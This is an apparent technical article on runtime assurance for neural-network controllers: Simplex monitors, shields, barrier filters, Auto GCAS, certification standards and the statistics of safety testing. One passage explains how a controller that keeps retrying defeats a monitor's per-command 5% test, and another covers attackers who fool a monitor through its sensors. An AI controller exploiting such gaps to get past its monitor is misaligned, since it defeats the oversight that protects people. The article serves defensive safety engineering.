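The half-foot margin in the last case is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor predicted the flights with the simulation's own model. A real aircraft at that speed covers half a foot in under a thousandth of a second, so the monitor would have to allow for wind and other sources of error. Computing time is another obstacle. The program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. One processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could look only about seven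 seconds ahead before the next commands were due.

### Shields for short lists of actions

If the plant has a finite number of states and the controller chooses from a short list of actions, a program can work out all the safe actions in advance. It first marks the unsafe states. Then it marks every state where all available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new ones. The marked states form the losing set of the previous section. In every other state at least one action is safe, and the shield permits only safe actions.

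Suppose a toy car moves along a row of squares at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 squares per step. It may change its speed by one before each move, and it crashes if the gap to an obstacle falls to zero. At speed 2 with a gap of 1, a crash is unavoidable, because even slowing to speed 1 takes the car into the obstacle. At speed 2 with a gap of 3, keeping the same speed would lead to that state, so the shield permits only slowing down.

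Some shields give the network the list of safe actions before it chooses, while others correct its choice afterwards. Both kinds can work during training and operation. Phan and colleagues point out that a plant with continuous states, such as a real car, first needs a finite approximation. The table of safe actions also grows quickly with the number of state variables, as it did for ACAS Xu.

### Changing a command as little as possible

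Switching to full braking is a strong reaction to a slightly unsafe proposal. A control-barrier filter instead looks for the permitted command closest to the one proposed:

minimize |u − u_proposed|², subject to the barrier condition on u

The barrier condition limits how fast the value of a function, similar to the barrier certificates of the previous section, may fall as the system nears danger. For many plants, enforcing this condition means solving a quadratic program, which computers can do quickly.

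For example, suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s with a gap of 16 m, and the network proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². Classical Simplex brakes fully, and half a second later the car is moving at 7.5 m/s and has 6 m more than it needs to stop. A filter that used the envelope as its condition would instead reduce the acceleration to about 0.87 m/s². This changes the network's command much less, but it uses up nearly all the spare distance, so the car must brake almost fully from the next round until it stops. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a condition that starts to restrict the commands earlier.

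Jäger and colleagues list several weaknesses of these filters. A suitable barrier function is hard to find for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators, and for some plants the optimization may take too long. When several limits apply at once, there may be no command that satisfies them all. They also warn that commands can chatter, or vary rapidly, when small changes in the state near the boundary turn a constraint on and off. Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, recommend filters partly because their commands vary smoothly and avoid the chatter of switching. The two groups probably have different conditions in mind, since a filter's output can be smooth when the measurements are smooth but jitter when they are noisy.

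Another option is to mix the two commands in proportions that depend on the distance from danger:

u = (1 − λ) · u_proposed + λ · u_fallback

Here λ, the weight given to the fallback's command, rises from 0 when the system is far from its limits to 1 at the boundary. If the network proposes coasting (0 m/s²) and the fallback proposes −5 m/s², λ = 0.8 gives −4 m/s². Mixing can be dangerous when the commands conflict. If the network steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, an even mixture sends the vehicle straight into it.

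*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a mixing filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and raises λ as the predicted margin shrinks. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the pilot tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the aircraft stayed within them every time. The filter was tested with a human pilot, not a neural network, but a pilot trying to break the limits is arguably a harder test than a network that has learned to respect them.

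### Several components in one machine

A self-driving machine may have separate programs for choosing a destination, steering along a route and controlling the motors. If each of n components has its own fallback, there are 2ⁿ combinations of active controllers, or 1,024 for ten components. A single monitor for the whole machine would need a recoverable set for each combination.

In the component-based Simplex design of Phan and colleagues, each component has a monitor that protects only its own contract, and a separate proof shows that the contracts together make the machine safe. Sometimes one component's switch to its fallback must trigger another's. The ground rover, for example, returns to a power station when its battery runs low. If planning switches to its fallback and sends the rover back, navigation must switch too, even if its own commands have been faultless, because only its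 fallback is guaranteed to keep the return trip within the energy budget.

### Giving control back

In early Simplex systems, the new controller stayed off after an unsafe command until a person re-enabled it. That suits a factory test, but a delivery robot would finish most of its trips under the slower fallback. A monitor can instead return control to the network as soon as its next command passes the switching rule. This is safe because the rule still checks every command, but it can make the system switch rapidly between the two controllers.

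Suppose the car has stopped 1 m from the lorry, and the network keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s². The command needs a gap of only 0.35 m, so the monitor admits it. Half a second later the car is moving at 1 m/s with 0.75 m to go. Accelerating further would need 1.15 m, so the fallback stops the car. The network then regains control and the car lurches forward and stops again, this time with 0.3 m left, so the monitor rejects the next command to accelerate. The car never hits the lorry, but the ride is uncomfortable, and such switching also wears out machinery.

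The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. If the monitor returned control only when the gap exceeded the stopping distance by 5 m, the car in the example would stay where it first stopped. In Neural Simplex, Phan and colleagues apply this idea to a simulated rover. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another takeover for at least four steps. For other machines, they simulate the network for several steps and return control if it would not trigger the fallback in that time.

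A monitor can also keep the machine under the fallback controller for a minimum time, known as a dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) does this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement. The dwell time is partly for comfort, but it also gives the robot time to settle before the next switch. Two controllers that each stabilize a machine can still make it unstable if it alternates between them too quickly.

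### Learning from refused commands

A network that regains control unchanged will probably make the same mistake again, so Neural Simplex retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network still proposes commands, but they don't reach the plant. A program simulates one step of each proposal, gives a large penalty if the monitor would have rejected it, and adjusts the network's parameters accordingly. Engineers would normally have to verify the network again after every change, but here the monitor protects the plant whatever the network has learned.

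Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points in a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 runs and was in control for 70,974 steps, and the network received one retraining update at each of those steps. They then tested the network without any protection from another 1,000 starting points, ending a run as soon as the network proposed an unrecoverable command.

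| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Target reached | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations that had caused trouble, improved the network more than another three million steps of ordinary training did. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the table doesn't show how well the retrained network would do in a new field. Eight unsafe runs in 1,000 would be far too many for a rover without a monitor.

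The second main study concerned an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood sugar and delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. It shows why a recoverable set must be defined by what happens after the fallback takes over. The device can't take insulin back out of the body, so the most its fallback can do is turn off the pump. A state is recoverable only if the patient's blood sugar would stay above the danger level with the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network and ran it on simulated patients. The fallback had to intervene in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained network never did.

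Another experiment suggests that a monitor can spoil a network's training. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an upright pendulum, and in some training runs they replaced each unsafe command with a safe one and let the network learn only from the replacement. When they removed this protection, all of these networks issued an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, usually within about 15 steps. Networks penalised for their own unsafe commands issued none in runs of 500 steps. The protected networks probably failed because they never learned what was wrong with the commands they had proposed.

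### Auto GCAS

The runtime-assurance system with the best-known service record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots by preventing fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it uses GPS and a digital terrain map. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and takes over when that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the terrain. The fallback on the F-16 is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

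Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting "recover" over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS took control. It levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

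The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions because a pilot who distrusts the system can turn it off. One pilot warned that a single false alarm would make many do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from their reactions that the system would not be a nuisance if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained for a successful recovery. At the student's average rate of descent, more than 900 ft/s, the aircraft would lose roughly 1,350 ft in that time.

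Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. In contract terms, these exclusions are preconditions, and the pilot has no protection when one is not met. Once the system takes over, it holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, so control does not alternate rapidly between system and pilot.

The U.S. Air Force reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016, and the F-35 received it in 2019. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which shows that a safety system can succeed without a proof covering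 every case.

### The ASTM standard

Auto GCAS is the first worked example in F3269, ASTM International's standard for runtime assurance in aircraft. The original edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was written mainly for drones but may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems.

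The standard divides the trusted part of the system into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. The complex function they supervise can be a neural network, or a car component whose source code the aircraft maker has never seen. The 2021 edition also makes it easier to upgrade that function after certification, which was the original purpose of Simplex. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it makes it possible to use filters as well as switches. Two of the other worked examples are a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an unmanned aircraft's flight control.

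F3269 therefore differs from the draft machine-learning standard ARP6983, which concerns how developers train and test the network itself. A network that can't meet the requirements for a critical function might still be acceptable if it is supervised by a monitor that does meet them. An aviation authority still has to accept that argument, and F3269 doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software.

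### Learned controllers under supervision

A learned controller has flown in orbit with a monitor. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes the LeLaR experiment, in which a network turned the small satellite InnoCube by commanding three reaction wheels once a second. An independent monitor would have stopped the network if it exceeded set limits, and later cut power to the wheels. The fallback was to do nothing, which was safe because InnoCube's solar panels supply enough power even when it tumbles. A robot arm holding another satellite would need a more active fallback. The monitor never had to intervene, so the flight is encouraging evidence about the network but little evidence of how well the switch would have worked.

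Jäger and colleagues tested their 2026 design on a physical robot, using a network trained by imitation. The robot stayed within its safety limits, and the system also kept it safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

A car can avoid every collision and still take the wrong exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulations with faulty high-level commands, in which vehicle-level protection was not enough to keep the mission correct. The framework therefore also checks the commands against the mission. The conclusion was the same when a pretrained highway-driving network supplied the commands.

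Simulated drones in *Aero-VPA* (2026) fared worse, crashing in between 22.2% and 42.8% of their missions even with a runtime shield active. The developers will fly real drones only once the safety layer performs better in simulation, and they plan to start on a tether in a netted arena. The shield stores the distances to obstacles for 15 seconds, and on a real drone the accuracy of those stored distances would be limited by how well the drone estimates its own movement.

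## What the safety of a switched system depends on

The main attraction of the Simplex architecture is that a manufacturer should be able to exchange the network without repeating the safety proof. But the proof has four premises:

- Every command passes through the monitor before it reaches the plant.
- The monitor knows the state accurately enough to judge the command.
- The fallback can keep the system safe from any state in which it takes over.
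- The plant behaves as its model predicts.

Many monitors in use satisfy these premises only most of the time. An emergency-braking system, for example, may miss some obstacles. Engineers then measure its coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents a crash. If a network causes one such situation every 1,000 km and the monitor's coverage is 90%, the car crashes once every 10,000 km on average. Updating the network can change the monitor's coverage, so a figure measured before the update may no longer apply.

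### A safer network in a less safe car

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this shortcut in a driving simulator. They saved a network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, with and without a monitor that detected obstacles by laser and braked for them. The monitor stayed the same throughout. The table compares two versions in heavy traffic.

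| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km, network alone | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km, network and monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations where the monitor could help, and the remaining crashes were harder to prevent. An engineer who reused the earlier coverage would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km across all traffic levels, instead of 0.174.

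These simulated cars crashed far more often than any real product would, and the simulation left out crashes caused by false alarms, so the numbers don't carry over to real roads. But they show that engineers can't assume that coverage will stay constant. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for the same assessment after changes to the monitor or the fallback, and for the checks to include response delays.

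The Simplex proof doesn't cover monitors that miss obstacles, so none of this contradicts it. But this raises the question of how good a monitor has to be before the choice of network no longer affects safety.

### Ten tries at a 5% test

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, answer this question with a theorem. They begin with a common kind of monitor that fails. It runs a statistical test on each proposed command and lets an unsafe one through with a probability of 5%. Many planners respond to a refusal by proposing something else, or produce a batch of commands and use one that passes. If all k proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

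1 − 0.95^k

This probability is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. A planner can reach these figures just by retrying after each rejection, even if it wasn't designed to defeat the test. Retrying adds no risk if the test makes the same error on every proposal, but if its errors never coincide, the risk is 5% times the number of proposals and reaches 100% at 20. An engineer who knows only the 5% figure can't rule out this last case.

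### Certifying a set of commands

The remedy is for the monitor to calculate the whole set of commands it will accept. This calculation doesn't use the network's proposals, so repeated proposals cannot change the set. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the monitor has bounds of 15.5 and 16.5 m on the gap. It uses the shorter gap and accepts any command from full braking up to an acceleration of about 0.44 m/s².

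Wan and colleagues call a command viable if it keeps the system within its contract and leaves the fallback able to take over. Let α be the probability that the set of commands the monitor accepts contains at least one that isn't viable. They prove that α is the highest probability with which any controller could get such a command carried out. No controller can exceed α, because the monitor rejects everything outside the set, and a controller that knew the true state could reach α by picking a non-viable command whenever the set contained one. A guarantee that covers every possible controller therefore has to limit α, and limiting the error rate for single proposals isn't enough.

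For a whole trip, the theorem gives this bound:

probability of breaking the contract ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η

- Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range that the monitor has estimated for it.
- εₜ is the probability that, at decision t, the monitor admits a command that isn't viable for every state in that range.
- η is the risk left over in the design-time proof, which covers the fallback and the plant model.

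The bound doesn't include the network, so it would still hold if a manufacturer replaced the network mid-trip, even with an adversarial one. A poor network only makes the fallback take over more often. Classical Simplex is the special case in which the monitor has the exact state and applies a fixed rule, so only η remains in the bound.

The theorem gives an exact condition for admitting commands but only a sufficient condition for safety. A monitor can admit a command that isn't viable without anything going wrong, because such a command only lacks a proof of safety. For example, if the car coasts at a gap of 14.9 m, it can no longer stop in time under the model, but the lorry may drive off or the brakes may be stronger than the model assumes.

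The guarantee also depends on the network being unable to bypass the monitor. A direct connection to the brakes would obviously bypass it, but so would a rule that skips the check when the network reports high confidence, because an overconfident network's wrong commands would then go unchecked. Letting the network remove commands from the certified set is harmless. The theorem covers a single monitor on the path to the plant, so a car with separate monitors for steering and braking would need a further argument.

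### A budget for 36,000 decisions

A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If engineers allow a failure risk of one in a million per hour and divide it equally among those decisions, each can have a failure probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too small for any realistic test programme to confirm.

Wan and colleagues avoid this by removing chance from the individual decisions. The monitor can use an ordinary calculation to turn a range of states into a set of commands. For the car, it puts the shortest gap and the highest speed in the range into the envelope formula. If the program is correct, every εₜ is zero. The state estimate then has a single probability of error for the entire hour, which is the chance that the true state leaves the estimated range at any point in that hour. The budget becomes Γ + η, and engineers could allow half a millionth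 for each.

They still have to justify that half a millionth. If a sensor's error can never exceed 0.5 m, the range follows without statistics, but someone has to justify the limit. A statistical range needs assumptions about the noise and must cover all the state variables together. If 13 variables each have a separate 95% range and their errors are independent, all 13 ranges contain the true values only 51% of the time.

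The range must also be valid for whichever network is driving, because the network determines where the car goes and which measurements it collects. Error limits calibrated on one network's trips may not hold for another's. A manufacturer who derives the range from recorded trips may have to record new trips after replacing the network, even if the monitor's code stays the same.

### When two states look the same

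Suppose again that gaps of 14 m and 16 m produce the same image in fog, but coasting at 10 m/s is safe only at 16 m. A monitor that allows coasting in 90% of cases at 16 m will also allow it in 90% of cases at 14 m. If it never allows coasting at 14 m, it will never allow it at 16 m.

The second theorem of Wan and colleagues extends this to images that differ slightly. Let β be the probability that the monitor refuses the command where it is safe, α the probability that its set contains an unsafe command in the other state, and δ the total variation distance between what the monitor observes in the two states. Then

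α + β + δ ≥ 1

The reasoning is the same as for detectors of unfamiliar images. The monitor admits coasting with a probability of at least 1 − β at 16 m and at most α at 14 m, and these two probabilities can differ by at most δ. If δ is 0.3 and engineers want the monitor to admit coasting at 16 m nine times out of ten, α must be at least 0.6.

Collecting more observations can help, but slowly. In one standard model with normally distributed noise, δ grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of observations. If a single observation gives a δ of no more than 0.05, a hundred give no more than 0.5. At ten observations a second, collecting a hundred takes ten seconds, in which the car would travel 100 m. If no sensor responds to the difference, more observations do not help.

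Engineers can still design a safe system in one of three ways. They can prove in advance that one of the two states never occurs, for instance because the car is kept off the road in fog. They can have the monitor allow only commands that are safe in both states, such as gentle braking in the fog. If no such command exists, the fallback has to take over. For example, if a taxiing aircraft's sensors can't determine which side of the centreline it is on, the fallback can stop it.

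Attackers can create this kind of ambiguity deliberately. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned controllers in mobile-phone networks, finds that earlier guarantees assume the monitor's estimation error is either zero or random. The strongest result it cites for random errors is by Kaczmarek, who bounds the risk over a limited time using the monitor's delays and its measured rates of missed and false alarms. If a monitor misses 1% of dangers independently at random, the chance of ten misses in a row is 10⁻²⁰, but an attacker who controls the sensor can cause all ten when the danger is greatest.

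### Taking over from the wrong state

The recoverable set depends on the plant model. For the car at 10 m/s, the monitor hands over at the latest when the gap is just over 10 m. On ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the car would hit the lorry at about 8.9 m/s, even though the monitor and the fallback had both worked as designed.

A fallback can also fail because of what happened before it took over. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) discusses the danger of rapid switching between individually stable controllers, which dwell times guard against. Suppose a vehicle has a sideways error x and a heading error y. At each step, one controller turns the pair (x, y) into (2y, 0), and the other turns it into (0, 2x). Either controller alone removes any error within two steps. If they alternate, an error of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then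 (8, 0).

A dwell time of two steps solves the problem here. In general, engineers need to know how the plant behaves under each controller to calculate the dwell time, so one that was long enough for the old network may be too short for the new one. The recoverable-set rule avoids this problem because its proof holds for any sequence of controllers. A simpler monitor that switches controllers when an alarm goes off does not have this guarantee.

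### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Even a verified monitor may contain a mistake, for example in its specification. Engineers therefore want to know how likely the network and monitor are to fail together, and multiplying their separate failure rates usually gives too low a figure. Suppose two programs fail only on the same hardest 1% of demands, where each fails one time in ten. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors on the hard demands are independent, they fail together on one demand in 10,000, while multiplying their overall rates would give one in a million.

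Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is correct. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

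Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so knowing it does not change the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand. The probability of system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

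In practice, assessors know neither number exactly, and doubts about one channel may spread to the other. If the complex channel fails a test, perhaps the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, return to this dependence between beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a probability C for causes that disable both channels:

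probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates when no common cause is present. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduces both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total falls only to about 10⁻⁵.

They derive a similar limit, M + F × P, on the rate of undetected failures when a monitor supervises a continuously running controller. M is the rate due to shared parts such as sensors, F is the controller's own failure rate, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once every 100 hours, P is 1 in 1,000 and M is one in a million per hour. The limit is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the network made errors ten times as often, the limit would rise to about 10⁻⁴ per hour.

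The network therefore affects the result of this formula, but not the bound of Wan and colleagues, which allows for the worst possible network, one that would trigger any fault in the monitor. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is incorrect would therefore have to count in full toward their bound. Littlewood and Rushby's figure is lower because it relies on the network making few dangerous errors, so a manufacturer who uses it needs new evidence about every new network.

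Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, objects that the pessimistic assumption has absurd consequences once tests produce failures. If an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does, a single test in which only the complex channel fails proves that the simple channel is perfect. In one example, an assessor who starts with a 50% belief that the simple channel is perfect becomes certain, after 5,000 tests with one such failure, that the system will never fail. If only the simple channel fails, even once, the belief in its perfection drops to zero and the calculation gives it no further credit. Popov also proves that the assumed independence may no longer hold after a series of failure-free tests, and calls the model brittle.

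The objection shows that an assumption chosen for caution can make assessors overconfident when they use it to learn from test results, though it doesn't refute the product bound for known values of p_A and p_B. For a car with a monitor, the assumption would imply that one successful intervention proved the monitor faultless. Popov also warns against recording only whether the whole system failed, since that record omits every failure of a single channel.

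### Causes that disable both

A network and a monitor that use the same camera can both miss a lorry when mud covers the lens. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of the same problem with shared maps and internal state estimates. Separate sensors help, but Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car had them, and its monitor's coverage still fell. The network and monitor may also rely on the same wrong assumption, as with the brakes on ice.

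Littlewood and Rushby describe such a failure on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one rated healthier was in charge. It calculated the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both pump computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

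The designers had probably added that condition to avoid false alarms, but it made the warning depend on the same faulty assessment of the computers' health that had left the pumps without commands. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have triggered a warning much earlier with little risk of false alarms.

### What interventions cost

A monitor's false alarms can be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls when the main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, and a monitor that treated such rates as a sign of faulty data had triggered a reset. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof of its correctness would not have prevented the incident.

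The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. A false fuel warning takes some of a pilot's attention, while hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of safe situations. At ten checks a second, a rate of 0.5% would mean 180 false alarms an hour, though many might belong to the same episode. Engineers can reduce the number by raising the alarm threshold, but *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that fewer interventions may then hide a decline in safety.

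A monitor can protect a vehicle without ensuring that it completes its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* reports simulations in which vehicles had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within a fuel budget. They completed 44% of their missions without a monitor and the same share with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety. The share rose to 73% with a monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still possible.

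That monitor had to predict far enough ahead. Extending its prediction from one step to four raised the share of missions the vehicles completed from 52% to 72% and reduced the fallback's interventions from about 17 per run to about five. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected 1% of harmless commands with one step, 8% with four and 2% with eight, so the sample was probably too small to show a trend. In all 30 missions that failed under the full monitor, the fallback acted but could not prevent the failure, and 24 of them also involved a failure of driving safety. A better monitor would not have been enough in those cases, because the fallback itself was too weak.

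### A system that runs mostly on its fallback

Zheng and colleagues emphasize that the fallback in a Simplex system only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the learned controller's job. A car whose fallback brakes to a standstill is safe even if the monitor rejects every command from the network, but in that case the network hasn't replaced the earlier controller, because it never drives the car.

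If the manufacturer replaced the controller to save memory or computation, keeping the old one as the fallback defeats the purpose. An aircraft that carries the full collision-avoidance tables in case the network fails needs more memory than before. A slow predictive controller that must be ready to take over at any moment still needs a fast processor. The replacement saves memory or computation only if the fallback is simpler than the old controller.

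If the network was meant to improve performance, whether it does depends on the number of interventions. Suppose a delivery robot needs 8 minutes for a trip under its network and 12 minutes under its fallback, and each handover adds 30 seconds. Eight handovers add 4 minutes, which is all the time the network could save. The robot would have arrived at the same time under the fallback alone, without the expense of training a network and building a monitor.

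A manufacturer can write a limit on interventions into the contract, such as two per trip. Unlike the safety guarantee, this promise depends directly on the network. Even with a perfect monitor, the manufacturer would have to test again whether the limit holds each time it replaced the network.

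## How much failure-free testing can show

A few hundred test trips are enough to check whether a network usually stays within two interventions per trip. Crashes are much rarer, so a good controller may finish its test programme without crashing, and the engineers then have to decide how much the clean record proves.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a controller fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is 2.996, or about 3. If the controller passes all n tests, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

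p < 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on that probability rises to about 4.7/n, and if two fail, it rises to about 6.3/n.

The bound works well for moderate claims. Auto GCAS made 1,670 test recoveries without a failure, which supports a failure probability below 0.18% per recovery. Prebet and colleagues' second highway network completed 1,000 simulated runs without a crash, which supports a crash probability below 0.3% per run. The network's thousands of counterexample regions don't contradict this figure, because the test traffic may rarely have led the car into them.

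The 95% describes the rule, not the individual controller. A controller with a failure probability of 3/n or more has at most a 5% chance of passing all n tests. But if a company submitted only such controllers, every one that passed would still have a failure probability of at least 3/n.

The bound also assumes that the tests contain the same mix of situations as real use, that engineers recognize every failure, and that the controller stays the same throughout. It doesn't hold if an adversary chooses the situations.

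### A requirement of one failure in a billion hours

For a controller that runs continuously, hours of operation replace the number of tests in the formula. The last column of the table assumes one unit running day and night.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
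| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row is a common limit for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, and it is not unreasonably strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems. But even with 1,000 units tested in parallel, it would take about 340 years to show that the limit had been met.

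Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the expected time to a first failure, assuming independent inputs and a constant probability of failure per input. They required a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table. At that rate, the first failure is expected after 10¹⁰ hours of operation, which would take 1.14 million years on one unit or 114 years on 10,000 units.

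Engineers normally repair a program when it fails, so Butler and Finelli also examined whether the trend of improvement could replace some of the testing. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault is rarer than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

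Faster testing helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. If a program receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is a much easier case, because demands on it are rare and the requirement is often milder. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance at the time never allowed a claim for software better than one failure in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 simulated demands would support that claim.

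### What to expect after a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini put the question differently. Given a failure-free period t₀, how likely is the system to run for a further time t without failing? They assumed a constant failure rate and tests that represent real use. They also had to describe the assessor's belief before the test, called the prior. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived

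P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about one chance in a million of running a billion.

An assessor with a favourable prior can claim more, but most of the support for the claim then comes from the prior. In one example, an assessor tests a system for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving the next million hours. The assessor can reach that conclusion only by essentially believing it before the test starts.

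A developer's past successes do not justify such a belief. If the assessor again starts with no opinion, and a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still about an 8% chance that the new product misses its target.

Both papers show a limit on evidence from testing, and neither shows that the software is unsafe. A controller might well have a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but its makers could not learn this from tests before they sold it. A safety proof does not have this limit, because it covers every run of the model.

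### 275 million miles

Testing is more feasible for road vehicles than for aircraft, because human drivers are less safe than airliners. Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. At that speed, the human rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some 270 times the aircraft limit.

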